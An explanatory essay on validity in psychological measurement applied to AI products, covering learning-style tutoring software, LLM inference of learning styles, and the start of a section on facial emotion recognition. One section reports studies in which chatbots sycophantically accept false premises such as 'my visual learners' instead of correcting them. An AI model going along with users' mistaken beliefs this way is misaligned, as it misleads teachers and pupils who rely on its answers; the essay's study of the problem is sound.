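# AI systems built on scientifically weak psychological constructs

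## Psychological constructs and the claims a product makes about them

A psychological construct is an attribute that people cannot observe directly and instead infer from indicators. They might infer anger from a raised voice, conscientiousness from a record of deadlines met, or honesty from answers to a questionnaire. Psychologists have tested people for such attributes for more than a century, and software companies now sell systems that attempt something similar automatically. These include tutoring programs that sort pupils by "learning style", cameras that report what a person feels, and hiring tools that estimate an applicant's personality from a CV or a recorded interview. Developers of language models face the same task when they score a model for honesty or train it to be warm.

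All of these systems output a number or category labeled with a psychological term. Even a perfectly repeatable output may not measure what its label names, and one that does may still be useless for the customer's purpose. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has terms for distinguishing these problems, though researchers have long disagreed about what its central term, validity, should mean.

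### From an attribute to a number

Even measuring height requires assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brings psychometric methods to computer science, starts from the equation x = h + e, where x is one reading of a person's height, h is the true height and e is the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging does not remove the error.

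Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly, so an analyst has to infer it from something observable. Jacobs and Wallach use the term "measurement model" for the rule that links the construct to the observations. The simplest model sets status equal to income. This ranks a wealthy artist with a small income too low, because status also includes wealth, education and occupation. Recording income adds further errors. Universal Credit, the British benefits system, counted a claimant's income over a rolling month, so a pay cheque from 30 March and the next one from 29 April could fall into a single period. When that happened, the claimant appeared to earn double and lost benefit.

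In machine learning, the measurement model is built into the training data. A label is the answer that the model learns to reproduce for a training example, and the training target is the quantity that developers train the model to predict or increase. Developers of software that selects American patients for extra care wanted to find those with the greatest needs, but they trained it to predict the future cost of each patient's care. Patients with poor access to care have lower costs for the same needs. In one such system, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have the same fault, so the usual check in machine learning, accuracy on new data, cannot reveal it.

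### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is how consistent a score is when someone measures the same thing again or in another way. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. Most of the other terms refer to one kind of such evidence, though writers disagree about whether content and criterion validity are parts of construct validity or separate from it. The examples below all use a questionnaire for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, careful and dependable.

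| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Scores stay the same over time if the attribute does | An employee scores 71 in March and 70 in May. |
| Inter-rater reliability | Different judges agree | Two supervisors who watch the same employee give nearly the same rating. |
| Parallel-forms reliability | Equivalent versions of a test give the same result | New wording for the questions leaves the employee's score where it was. |
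| Internal consistency | The items of a test go together | People who say they plan ahead also tend to say they finish what they start. |
| Face validity | The test looks right | A manager reads the questions and finds them sensible. |
| Content validity | The test covers the whole construct | The questions ask about care and persistence as well as tidiness. |
| Criterion validity | Scores predict an outcome that matters | High scorers go on to miss fewer deadlines. |
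| Convergent validity | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | The ranking resembles that from an established questionnaire. |
| Discriminant validity | Scores stay separate from measures of different constructs | Scores have little to do with vocabulary. |

If a score is unreliable, there is no need to check it against the rest of the table. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience who received 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next from a statistical model based on pupils' test results. Teaching skill does not change that much in a year. A reliable score may still measure something other than what it is meant to.

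Agreement between tests can also mislead. COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of rival programs that also count arrests. This would look like convergent validity even though the programs share a flaw, since police make false arrests and many crimes lead to no arrest.

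Criterion validity does not depend on the name of the score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks and cares only about the work it may predict. Such a test can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. But if the employer uses the score to write "careful" or "careless" in an applicant's file, the employer also needs evidence that the test measures carefulness.

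### What makes a score valid

Cronbach and Meehl mainly address the harder case, in which no single outcome can stand for the attribute. Suppose that a test, X, correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) We can use X to predict sweating without interpreting the correlation. Calling X a test of proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest and those diagnosed with psychopathic personality score lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against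 the ambition interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of such expected relations a nomological network, and in their account a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

They also show how to express the result in rough numbers. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation reflects something other than creativity. If the test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require some creativity, then 36% is a tentative minimum for the share that reflects creativity. The true share lies between 36% and 84%, which is a very wide range for anyone who wants to use the test on individuals.

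When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. A researcher may keep the test and revise the theory, provided that new data support the revision. People who only use the test do not have this option. Cronbach and Meehl place the burden of proof on the test, and hold that until evidence supports it, it can suggest ideas about a person but cannot justify a final decision.

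Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended validity to cover what people do with a score as well as what it means. Validity in this sense is not a property of the test itself, so the same questionnaire might be valid for career advice and invalid for dismissals. A test can leave out part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation, or measure something extra, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. An example of the second is a science test written in prose so dense that poor readers fail it. Whether the extra is a fault depends on the claim. If a job requires reading as well as science, the dense prose may help the score predict performance, but the score is still wrong as a measure of how much science the person knows.

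Messick counts the social consequences of testing as evidence on validity. Harm counts against validity if it comes from a gap in the test or from something irrelevant in it, but harm that follows from an accurate score is a policy problem. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, welcomes the definition in the joint standards of three American professional bodies, which treats interpretation and use as one idea. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are incompatible concerns, and that using one word for both has held the field back. Cizek has the better case for inspecting products, because a vendor can easily offer one kind of evidence when a customer needs the other.

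Michael Kane, a measurement theorist, turned Messick's outlook into a working method. Anyone who proposes to use a score writes out the argument that leads from the test performance to the conclusion, including every assumption, and then looks for evidence on each assumption. Stronger conclusions need more evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's success is fair evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence for a general claim about human-level reasoning.

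*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects most of this. It defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), had already set out the reasoning at length. If scores only had to fit a network of expected correlations, a test could count as valid for an attribute that does not exist, and Borsboom cannot see how "this test measures the attitude to nuclear energy" and "attitudes do not exist" could both be true. Researchers gather evidence to validate a test, but on this view validity is the fact they hope to establish, and it has no degrees. They should therefore study how the attribute produces the score and spend less effort on correlations with other attributes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin,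 2027) applies the same requirement to language models, whose questionnaire answers can yield respectable statistics before anyone has shown what in the model, if anything, the scores refer to.

The causal definition requires that an attribute exist and affect the test scores, but it requires little else. A test of anger that responded faintly to anger and strongly to ten other things would pass, since Borsboom leaves how well a test measures to the technical literature. Borsboom also concedes that the claim behind a valid test is difficult to prove or refute. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the causal account and Kane's as complementary, with the causal account defining validity and Kane's addressing how to establish it. That seems right for a buyer, who should ask about much more than what causes the scores.

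The choice of account also determines what calling a construct "invalid" can mean. For Messick and Kane, only interpretations and uses are valid or invalid, so the critic has to name the one that fails. For Borsboom, a test is invalid if the attribute does not exist or has no influence on the scores. This definition does not cover a critic who says "learning styles are invalid" and means that pupils may well have measurable preferences about how to study, but gain nothing when teaching follows them. A developer who hears only the word "invalid" cannot tell whether to drop the idea, look for a better signal or stop basing one particular decision on a sound score.

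### Four links from signal to benefit

A product's claim is easier to inspect when it is split into steps: a signal yields a score, the score represents a construct, the construct justifies a decision, and the decision brings a benefit. Each step needs its own evidence.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to score | A person's score holds steady when nothing relevant has changed | Repeated recordings; other devices, formats or wordings; agreement between raters |
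| Score to construct | Scores differ because people differ in the attribute | What the labels record; convergent and discriminant correlations; experiments that alter the attribute and track the score |
| Construct to decision | The attribute matters for this decision and these people | Criterion validity for the outcome at stake; errors around the cut-off |
| Decision to benefit | People fare better than they would without the product | A controlled comparison with current practice, side effects included |

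Freiesleben and Zezulka describe Kane's method as four steps, and these apply at every link: stating the inference, listing the conditions under which it holds, gathering evidence for and against those conditions, and limiting the inference to what the evidence supports.

Calmline, a hypothetical product, analyses recordings of call-centre staff and gives each agent a patience score from 0 to 100, based on speaking speed, pauses, interruptions and loudness. Its developers trained it on 5,000 calls that supervisors had marked as patient or impatient. The call centre sends its angriest callers to agents who score above 70, and the vendor promises fewer complaints. The vendor's only evidence is that Calmline matches the supervisors' verdict on 90% of new calls. If supervisors mark 85% of calls as patient, that is only five percentage points above the majority baseline, the accuracy of always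 guessing the most common class.

The centre can check the link from signal to score by comparing each agent's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered calls from the same week, and then on calls from the office and from home. Suppose the odd and even scores agree well, but scores drop by twelve points at home because a delay on the line makes agents talk over the caller. Calmline's score then partly reflects the internet connection, and the vendor has to fix that before anyone considers whether the score measures patience.

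The 90% figure is relevant to whether the score measures patience, but it shows only that Calmline reproduces supervisors' ratings, not that supervisors can recognise patience. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient had straightened a crooked desk blotter. A rating like that is no better a standard than the test it is used to check. Calmline's supervisors may be mistaking slow speech for patience. If the scores correlate .70 with slowness of speech, and patience is unrelated to speed, then about half of the reliable variation in the scores (.70 squared is .49) is irrelevant to patience. Calmline also ignores words, so an agent who speaks slowly would score well even while insulting callers. Scripted calls would give better evidence. An actor could ask an agent the same question twice on one call and ten times on another.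 A score that measures patience should fall as the agent's patience runs out, and it should not depend on the agent's native language.

Even if the score does measure patience, the decision still assumes that angry callers need a patient agent, when they may need one with the authority to refund them. The centre can check its past records to see whether, among agents who took angry calls, the patient ones drew fewer complaints. It also needs to check the cut-off. If an agent's score varies by five points from week to week, the centre cannot tell a 69 from a 71, yet the cut-off gives those two agents very different working days.

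Even a score that predicts complaints may bring no benefit once the centre acts on it. Agents rated patient would take abuse all day, and they might tire of it or resign. To test for a benefit, the centre could switch Calmline on at a random half of its sites and compare complaints, waiting times and resignations with the other half. A good result would show that Calmline helps, but not that its score measures patience. Complaints might fall because slow talkers tend to be senior staff who know the refund rules. The centre could then route calls by seniority and save the licence fee, and it would have no grounds for calling anyone impatient.

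Kane's last step is to narrow the claim. Calmline's vendor could honestly sell a program that finds calls supervisors would probably mark as impatient, and supervisors who cannot listen to every call might want one. Salaudeen and colleagues make the general point that a measurement that doesn't support the broadest claim made about it can still support a narrower one.

### Contested, unsupported and refuted claims

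Evidence on a link can be missing, mixed or negative, and critics of a product often use the same words for all three. A claim is contested when informed people disagree about it. Sometimes they disagree about what a word means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and a colleague who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence then persuades the colleague that a test works and the researcher that it does not. A claim is unsupported when nobody has produced adequate evidence for it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, thinks this is common because few researchers carry out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, which leaves the construct validity of many popular measures unknown. A claim is refuted when sound studies that could have found the predicted effect did not find it. One disappointing study seldom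 refutes a claim, because a prediction can fail for many other reasons. A buyer has reason to hold off in either case, but a researcher has good reason to run the missing study only when the claim is unsupported.

Each of these labels applies to a single link, and products tend to fail at different links. Learning-style software usually fails between decision and benefit, because its value depends on the matching hypothesis, the claim that people learn more when teaching fits their style. Emotion recognition from faces usually fails between score and construct, because its labels record the emotion an actor poses or an observer perceives, rather than the emotion the person feels. Personality scoring in hiring is usually weakest between construct and decision, where the score has to predict job performance, though audits of hiring tools first have to establish whether an applicant's score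 is stable.

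## Testing whether the construct helps: learning styles in tutoring software

A tutoring program that adapts to learning styles must first assign each pupil a style, usually by questionnaire. The best-known scheme, VARK, scores pupils on four ways of taking in information: visual, auditory, read/write and kinesthetic (learning by handling and doing). The highest score becomes the pupil's style. Developers of adaptive software also widely use the Felder-Silverman model, which has four scales with a label at each end. The labels describe preferences: active (trying things out) or reflective (thinking them over), sensing (concrete, practical material) or intuitive (theory), visual (pictures) or verbal (words), and sequential (going step by step) or global (seeing the whole first). The model's questionnaire has 44 items, 11 for each scale, and a pupil gets the label of whichever end scores higher.

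*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008), a review of the evidence by four cognitive psychologists, cites a count of 71 learning-style schemes and describes an active market for tests and training. In 2008 one vendor charged about $5 to classify a student and $1,225 for a basic certification course.

### Liking a format and learning from it

People have preferences about how to study. Pashler and colleagues regard this as beyond dispute, because people give fairly similar answers when they retake a questionnaire. The answers also predict some behaviour. The psychologists Massa and Mayer built a computer lesson on electronics and found that college students who said they liked pictures tended to choose help in pictures, while those who said they liked words tended to choose text.

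The connection with ordinary study habits looks weaker. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes students who knew their VARK preferences, but nearly 70% of them did not use study techniques that matched. Preferences may also depend on the topic and change over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research*. A program that asks students for their preference once in September and keeps the answer all year may therefore rely on one that is out of date or wrong for the topic.

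The matching hypothesis claims that people learn more when taught in the format they prefer, but preferring a format is poor evidence of learning more from it. A runner may prefer flat routes but get fitter on hills. Preference is also a poor guide to ability. Massa and Mayer found almost no relation between how much students liked pictures and their measured skill with visual material.

Pashler and colleagues, who call the idea the "meshing hypothesis", think that much of its appeal arises because parents want schools to treat their children as individuals, and because it is more comfortable to blame a pupil's poor results on the wrong kind of lesson than on ability or effort. These reasons do not count against the hypothesis, but they mean that its popularity is not evidence for it.

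### An experiment that could support matching

To find out whether teaching to a style helps, researchers need an experiment in which some pupils get the "wrong" lesson. Pashler and colleagues set four conditions:

1. The researchers sort learners into at least two groups by their measured style.
2. Within each group, they assign learners at random to one of at least two ways of teaching.
3. All the learners take the same final test.
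4. The way of teaching that works best for one group is not the one that works best for another.

The result in the last condition is a crossover interaction. Suppose a school identifies 100 visual and 100 auditory learners. It teaches half of each group about volcanoes with diagrams and the other half with a recording, then gives everyone the same test, marked out of 100. The mean scores in this invented example show a crossover:

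| | Diagrams | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 72 | 64 |
| Auditory learners | 63 | 71 |

Visual learners gain eight points from diagrams, and auditory learners gain eight from the recording. The school's average is 71.5 if it matches every pupil, and 67.5 if it gives everyone diagrams or everyone the recording. Using the questionnaire to match pupils therefore adds an average of four points per pupil, which the school can weigh against the cost of making two versions of each lesson.

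A second invented result looks similar at first glance:

| | Diagrams | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 76 | 62 |
| Auditory learners | 70 | 66 |

In this school, diagrams work better for both groups. Matched pupils still average 71 and mismatched pupils 66, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a five-point gain from matching. The school would do better to give everyone diagrams, which would bring the average to 73, and stop buying the questionnaire.

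The second table is easy to misread as support for matching lessons to learning styles. Visual learners beat auditory learners on the diagram lesson, and auditory learners beat visual learners on the recording, so the lines for the two groups would cross on a graph with lesson type along the bottom. Pashler and colleagues warn against this misreading. The columns show which pupils do best with a given lesson, but a teacher has to choose a lesson for a given pupil, which means comparing the results along each row. People do differ in specific abilities, and a pupil with a good ear may well score highest on listening tasks while still learning more from a diagram.

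A result could meet all four conditions even if the matching hypothesis were false. If visual learners did best with recordings and auditory learners with diagrams, the result would qualify because the questionnaire would still help the school choose lessons. Pashler and colleagues also accept that sorting students might be worthwhile if a costly lesson helped one group and made no difference to the other. They looked for results of that kind in the learning-styles literature and found none.

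### What the experiments found

By 2008 researchers had written several thousand articles on learning styles, but Pashler and colleagues found only one study in education that arguably met their conditions. In that study, Sternberg and colleagues tested 324 gifted high school students for analytical, creative and practical ability and taught them psychology in ways that did or did not suit their strongest ability. Matched students did better on two of three kinds of assessment. Pashler and colleagues were not persuaded, because Sternberg and colleagues analysed about a third of the students, left out some extreme scores without specifying why, and did not give the plain average marks. The lessons also did not correspond to any of the popular commercial schemes.

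Several better experiments found no support for matching. Massa and Mayer tried nearly 20 ways of separating visual from verbal learners and found no benefit from matching the help screens in an electronics lesson to the student. Cook and colleagues taught 123 hospital doctors in training and predicted that "sensing" learners would do better if the problem came before the explanation, and "intuitive" learners if the explanation came first, but the results did not support this. Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no adequate reason to use style tests, but also pointed out that many versions of the idea had never been properly tested and so were unsupported, not refuted.

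A meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) published in 2024 appears more favourable to matching. It covers 21 experiments with 1,712 participants, nearly all on visual, auditory or verbal styles. Students whose lessons matched their style scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher (g = 0.31, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and a gain of 0.31 would lift an average student above about 62% of the comparison group. However, the effects vary greatly between studies, with a standard deviation of almost 0.9, nearly three times the average effect.

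Matching can produce an average gain even when one lesson is better for everyone, as the second invented table shows. One of the 21 experiments comes close to that pattern. Cuevas and Dawson asked 183 students to remember statements by picturing them or thinking about how they sounded. Picturing worked far better for both groups, so matching raised "visual" learners' scores by about two standard deviations and lowered "auditory" learners' scores by nearly three.

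The crossover is the better test, and it appeared in only 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26%. The meta-analysis counted a crossover whenever matched students in at least two style groups came out ahead, even slightly. Nearly all the experiments compared two groups. If matching did nothing and the results varied at random, each group would have an even chance of coming out ahead, so both would do so about a quarter of the time. This comparison is rough, because some of the measures come from the same students. Some of the 11 also show large gains in both groups, but the largest come from an experiment with 13 learners of English. Four more come from one experiment with only 15 "verbal" learners.

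The quality of the studies is also a problem. Only five of the 21 met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, which rates education research in the United States. The others failed mainly because researchers had not reported how reliable their tests were. In 85% of the studies, researchers also dropped participants whose scores did not point clearly to one style. One experiment dropped 73 of its 107 fifth-grade pupils for this reason, but a tutoring program would have to teach all of them.

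Expectations may explain part of the gain, since most of the students answered questions about their style shortly before the lesson. Moser and Zumbach gave students a style questionnaire and then told them a false result. The students learned more from material that matched the false label, and matching their actual style made no difference. If the same effect produced the gains in other experiments, a program could assign styles at random and work just as well.

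The meta-analysts advise against widespread adoption despite finding a positive average effect. Matching requires at least two versions of every lesson, and other changes achieve as much with one version. Breaking a lesson into sections that learners take at their own pace has an effect size of about 0.32, and speaking the words that accompany pictures instead of printing them has one of about 0.70. The experiments with a crossover also had no evident common feature, so a developer cannot tell when matching would work. Labels can also do harm. EducationHQ's *The nonsense learning styles myth has made a huge comeback* reports a 2023 British study in which parents, teachers and children rated "visual learners" as more intelligent than "hands-on learners".

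### Why correlational studies look better

In 2025 John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary, education researchers at the University of Melbourne, tried to explain why support for learning styles keeps reappearing in the literature. Using 17 meta-analyses, they separated studies that test matching instruction to learning styles from those that only correlate style scores with achievement. The effect of matching was d = 0.04 and the average correlation was r = .24, according to their abstract in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). The d is in the same unit as g, so an effect of 0.04 would lift an average student above about 52% of the comparison group.

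In a correlational study, students fill in a questionnaire, and the researcher checks whether their scores correlate with their marks. Nobody receives a matched or mismatched lesson. Many questionnaires ask about things that would help almost anyone. Kolb's Learning Styles Inventory, for example, asks people whether they like to analyse things and break them down into parts. Students who do this will probably get better marks in most classes, however the teacher presents the material. The questionnaire has then measured a learning strategy, which students can learn, and the researcher has called it a style. Hattie and O'Leary found that correlational studies often mix up the two. Carl Hendrick, a professor of education quoted by EducationHQ, adds that many of these studies ignore what students already know, which has a much stronger influence on results.

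A correlation of .24 means that the questionnaire and the marks share about 6% of their variation. The questionnaire therefore has some criterion validity, and a school might use it to spot pupils who need help with study habits, but the correlation is no reason to change the format of anyone's lessons. It is easy to mistake for support because an r of .24 converts to a d of roughly 0.5, so an average that mixes both kinds of study can look respectable. Evidence for Learning's *Learning styles* reports that Hattie's 2009 synthesis of eight meta-analyses produced an average of 0.41. Even then, he did not count it as evidence that the approach works, and he attributed much of it to confusion among researchers. He told EducationHQ that supporters of learning styles have since moved further from testing the matching hypothesis and towards looking for correlates.

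The two estimates for matching, 0.31 and 0.04, come from different collections of studies, and the lower one lies just outside the other's confidence interval. A buyer does not need to settle which is closer to the truth, because even the higher one doesn't show that different pupils need different lessons. Only a crossover can show that. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that rates teaching methods for schools, found no study of learning styles that met the inclusion criteria for its review, last updated in October 2025, so it gives no estimate of pupils' progress. Fair tests of the general claim that pupils learn more when teaching fits their VARK style have not shown a dependable crossover, and there have been enough of them that a developer should not build on the claim. Some narrower versions remain untested.

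### What AI studies of learning styles measure

Developers have continued to build on learning styles. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026) reviews 41 studies that connect AI or other educational software with the VARK, Felder-Silverman, Kolb, or Honey and Mumford models. Its tables list each study's contribution and its technology or questionnaire, but have no column for outcomes and no effect sizes.

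Going by those short descriptions, about a dozen of the 41 try to predict or detect a student's style, so they measure success by agreement with a questionnaire. Others study preferences and feelings, such as which online media students like, whether they accept a technology, or how confident and frustrated they feel while programming. Two use the correlational design again, relating students' styles to their marks. Very few appear to measure what students learn once a program has adapted their lessons. Vanegas and colleagues assessed academic performance and satisfaction in a virtual course that adapts to VARK styles. Sanjabi and Montazer reported that tailoring lessons with Kolb's questionnaire improved both performance and satisfaction. Neither description mentions students who received lessons meant for another style, and without such a group nobody can tell whether the tailoring helped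 or the new lessons were better regardless of style.

Student satisfaction is a weak substitute for a test of learning. According to the University of Michigan summary, many studies of learning styles count satisfaction as success, although students' impressions of how well a class went are generally inaccurate. A pupil who asked for videos and got them has good reason to be satisfied, even without learning anything from them.

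Nawarathne and colleagues acknowledge the criticism, citing Pashler's review, but reply that generative AI makes rigid matching unnecessary. A language model can produce the same content as text, speech, pictures and exercises, and students can choose what suits them at the time. This is a reasonable design, and it avoids restricting a pupil to one format because of a questionnaire. But if every pupil sees every format, the program doesn't need the questionnaire or a style score. The justification for the design then has to be evidence that several formats help pupils in general. Good evidence of that kind exists for some combinations, such as pictures with spoken explanation.

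The claim that pupils learn more when they choose their own format needs a separate test, because they may choose what they like over what teaches them. In Massa and Mayer's lesson, students tended to choose help that matched their stated preferences, but giving them such help did not improve their scores. A developer can test the claim by letting a randomly selected half of pupils choose a format while the program gives the other half the format that works best on average.

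The review later departs from its own reply. Its tables pair each style with a tool, such as an image generator for visual learners and text-to-speech for auditory ones, and Nawarathne and colleagues propose aligning each style with suitable tools, which again assumes the matching hypothesis. Generative AI weakens the old objection that making several versions of each lesson costs too much, but lower costs are not evidence that different pupils need different versions.

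### Inferring a style from conversation

Some developers hope to replace the questionnaire with a language model that infers a student's learning style from what the student writes. Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They recruited 270 undergraduates, who filled in the Felder-Silverman questionnaire and then worked through an open-ended problem with a chatbot, on a topic such as cybersecurity or environmental science. Removing incomplete, superficial and off-task conversations left 153 students and 1,650 student messages. Both models labelled each conversation on three scales. The researchers left out the visual–verbal scale because the chat contained only text.

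Each model did the task twice, once with only instructions and once with 60 labelled conversations from other students added (few-shot prompting). The table gives accuracy, meaning agreement with the questionnaire, next to the majority baseline.

| Scale | Majority baseline | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 60 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active–reflective | 52.3% | 58% | 56% | 53% | 54% |
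| Sensing–intuitive | 74.5% | 70% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Sequential–global | 64.1% | 67% | 57% | 64% | 61% |

An accuracy of 73% is below the baseline. Of the 153 students, 114 were sensing learners according to the questionnaire, so a program that ignored the conversations and always answered "sensing" would have been right 74.5% of the time. Both models did worse than that in both runs. The largest improvement over a baseline in the table is less than six percentage points, from GPT-4o's 58% on the active–reflective scale.

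Accuracy also doesn't show which students a model gets wrong. In the run with examples, GPT-4o correctly labelled 112 of the 114 sensing learners and none of the 39 intuitive ones. It had found 11 of the 39 without examples, so the examples made it worse at recognising the smaller group, even as its overall accuracy rose from 70% to 73%. Zamanifard and colleagues therefore rely more on measures that give both groups equal weight, such as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sensing learners and the share of intuitive learners that a model labels correctly. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy with examples was 49%, slightly below the 50% that a program would score by always giving the same answer.

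On the active–reflective scale the labels were almost evenly split, so a model could not do well by favouring one side. Without examples, GPT-4o called 122 of the 153 students reflective, while Gemini called 148 of them active. The two models must therefore have given opposite labels to at least 117 students after reading the same conversations. When two raters disagree that often, the score is too unreliable to support a decision about an individual pupil. This product would therefore fail at the link from signal to score, regardless of whether matching works.

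The questionnaire labels also have weaknesses. They are based on what students say about themselves, and a student who answers six items one way and five the other gets the same label as one who answers all 11 the same way. Some of the models' errors may therefore concern students who have no clear preference. Zamanifard and colleagues do not claim that the styles are fixed traits, and they suggest that tutoring systems offer both step-by-step explanations and overviews so that a wrong label does not limit anyone. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also old models, and a current one might agree with the questionnaire more often, but that would help students only if teaching to the label helps them.

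### Chatbots that accept the premise

A general-purpose chatbot can bring learning styles into a lesson even when its developer never planned to use them, because teachers ask for them. Surveys by Dekker and colleagues found that 93% of British and 96% of Dutch teachers believed pupils learn better in their preferred style. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (2025), Richter, Spitzer and colleagues tested how GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 respond to 20 such neuromyths, which are popular misconceptions about the brain and learning.

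When the researchers presented a myth as a plain statement and asked whether it was correct, the models gave the wrong answer 26–27% of the time. Surveys of teachers typically find error rates of 40–60%. The researchers then wrote questions that took the myth for granted, as a teacher might. The learning styles question asked for teaching ideas for "my visual learners". The models failed to point out the mistake in 51–66% of their replies to these questions. Going along with a myth that they could often recognise when asked directly is an example of sycophancy, in which a model follows the user's view even when that view is wrong.

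Asking chatbots to rely on scientific evidence reduced the failure rate only to 36–64%, while asking them to correct unsupported assumptions reduced it to 14–24%. These figures are averages over the 20 myths, so the rate for learning styles may be higher or lower. They also do not measure how much a teacher's lesson would suffer, since a chatbot that accepts the phrase "visual learners" may still suggest diagrams that would help the whole class.

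Other studies suggest that the tendency depends on the model. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 myths from across psychology. The models accepted 8–24% of them when the question was neutral, and generally more when the user began with "I truly believe". Given short passages that argued for each myth, Llama 3 accepted 65% and the newer Llama 4 only 4%. *Check My Work?* (2025), which measures sycophancy in simulated schoolwork, found that GPT-4.1 switched to an answer suggested by the user on 6% of all questions, and that more capable models tend to be less sycophantic.

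A developer should therefore test the model that the product uses, with questions that assume the myth as well as questions about it. The risk is greatest if the program's hidden instructions describe the pupil as a visual learner, since the model then receives the false premise in every conversation. The developer can delete that line with no loss. For teachers' questions, an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions is worth trying, although in Richter's tests between one in seven and one in four such assumptions still went uncorrected.

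### What tutoring software can adapt to

Pashler and colleagues reject learning-style tests, but they consider it undeniable that the best teaching method often differs between individuals. They point to prior knowledge as a critical reason, since new learning builds on old. Many experiments, including work by McNamara and colleagues, show that the best conditions for learning depend on what a student already knows.

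Prior knowledge is also easier to use in deciding what to teach. Before teaching a pupil to add ⅓ and ¼, for example, a program can ask for a common denominator for the two fractions. If the pupil cannot find one after several tries, the program has good reason to teach that step first, and it can check afterwards whether the pupil has learned it. A label such as "global learner" gives no comparable guidance. One item is not enough to measure prior knowledge, though, because a pupil may get it wrong through a typing slip or a hard word in the question. The program also has to keep checking, because what a pupil knows changes quickly, sometimes within a single lesson.

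Some improvements help students in general and need no adaptation, such as dividing a lesson into sections and speaking the words that accompany pictures. Adding pictures to text tends to help beginners more than students who know the subject, but this is not a crossover, because the pictures don't leave the more advanced students worse off. A program can show the pictures to everyone and use its information about each student to choose the difficulty and the amount of explanation.

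Software can also teach the learning strategies that questionnaires have mistaken for styles. The University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?* lists several with far stronger evidence, including summarising and retrieval practice, in which students recall material from memory instead of rereading it. The software can ask a pupil to explain yesterday's topic before showing the page again. Hattie warns that a strategy's value depends on how a student uses it, and Hattie and O'Leary recommend strategies that fit the task. Retrieval practice, for example, may work well for vocabulary but help less when a pupil does not yet understand a proof.

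A product based on a better-supported idea still has to pass the test that learning styles failed. A vendor who claims that software adapts to prior knowledge should be able to show that beginners and advanced pupils in its own courses do best with different lessons. To test this, the vendor can sort pupils by a pretest, randomly assign the pupils in each group to the basic or the advanced version, and give everyone the same final test. If both groups do best with the basic version, the school needs only that version.

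## Checking what the labels record: emotion recognition from faces

Learning-style software fails because a pupil's score gives a school no good reason to change the lesson. Emotion recognition usually fails at an earlier step, because the score doesn't represent the feeling it names. In 2018 Microsoft offered the Emotion API, which took images of a face and returned a confidence value for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. Microsoft's website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage as an example of a belief common among companies, courts and schools.

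The labels on the training images usually don't record what the person felt, but a customer who read that page would think a high value for anger meant that the person was angry.

### From a picture to a label

The program first locates the face and crops the picture around it, then turns the face into numbers. One method uses the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system assigns a number to each visible movement, called an action unit. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow, and action unit 12 is a raised lip corner. The codes describe only movement, so someone has to add a rule to link them to emotion, such as that raised cheeks (unit 6) and raised lip corners together mean happiness. The other method trains a neural network on the pixels and the labels to find whatever patterns in the pixels predict the labels.

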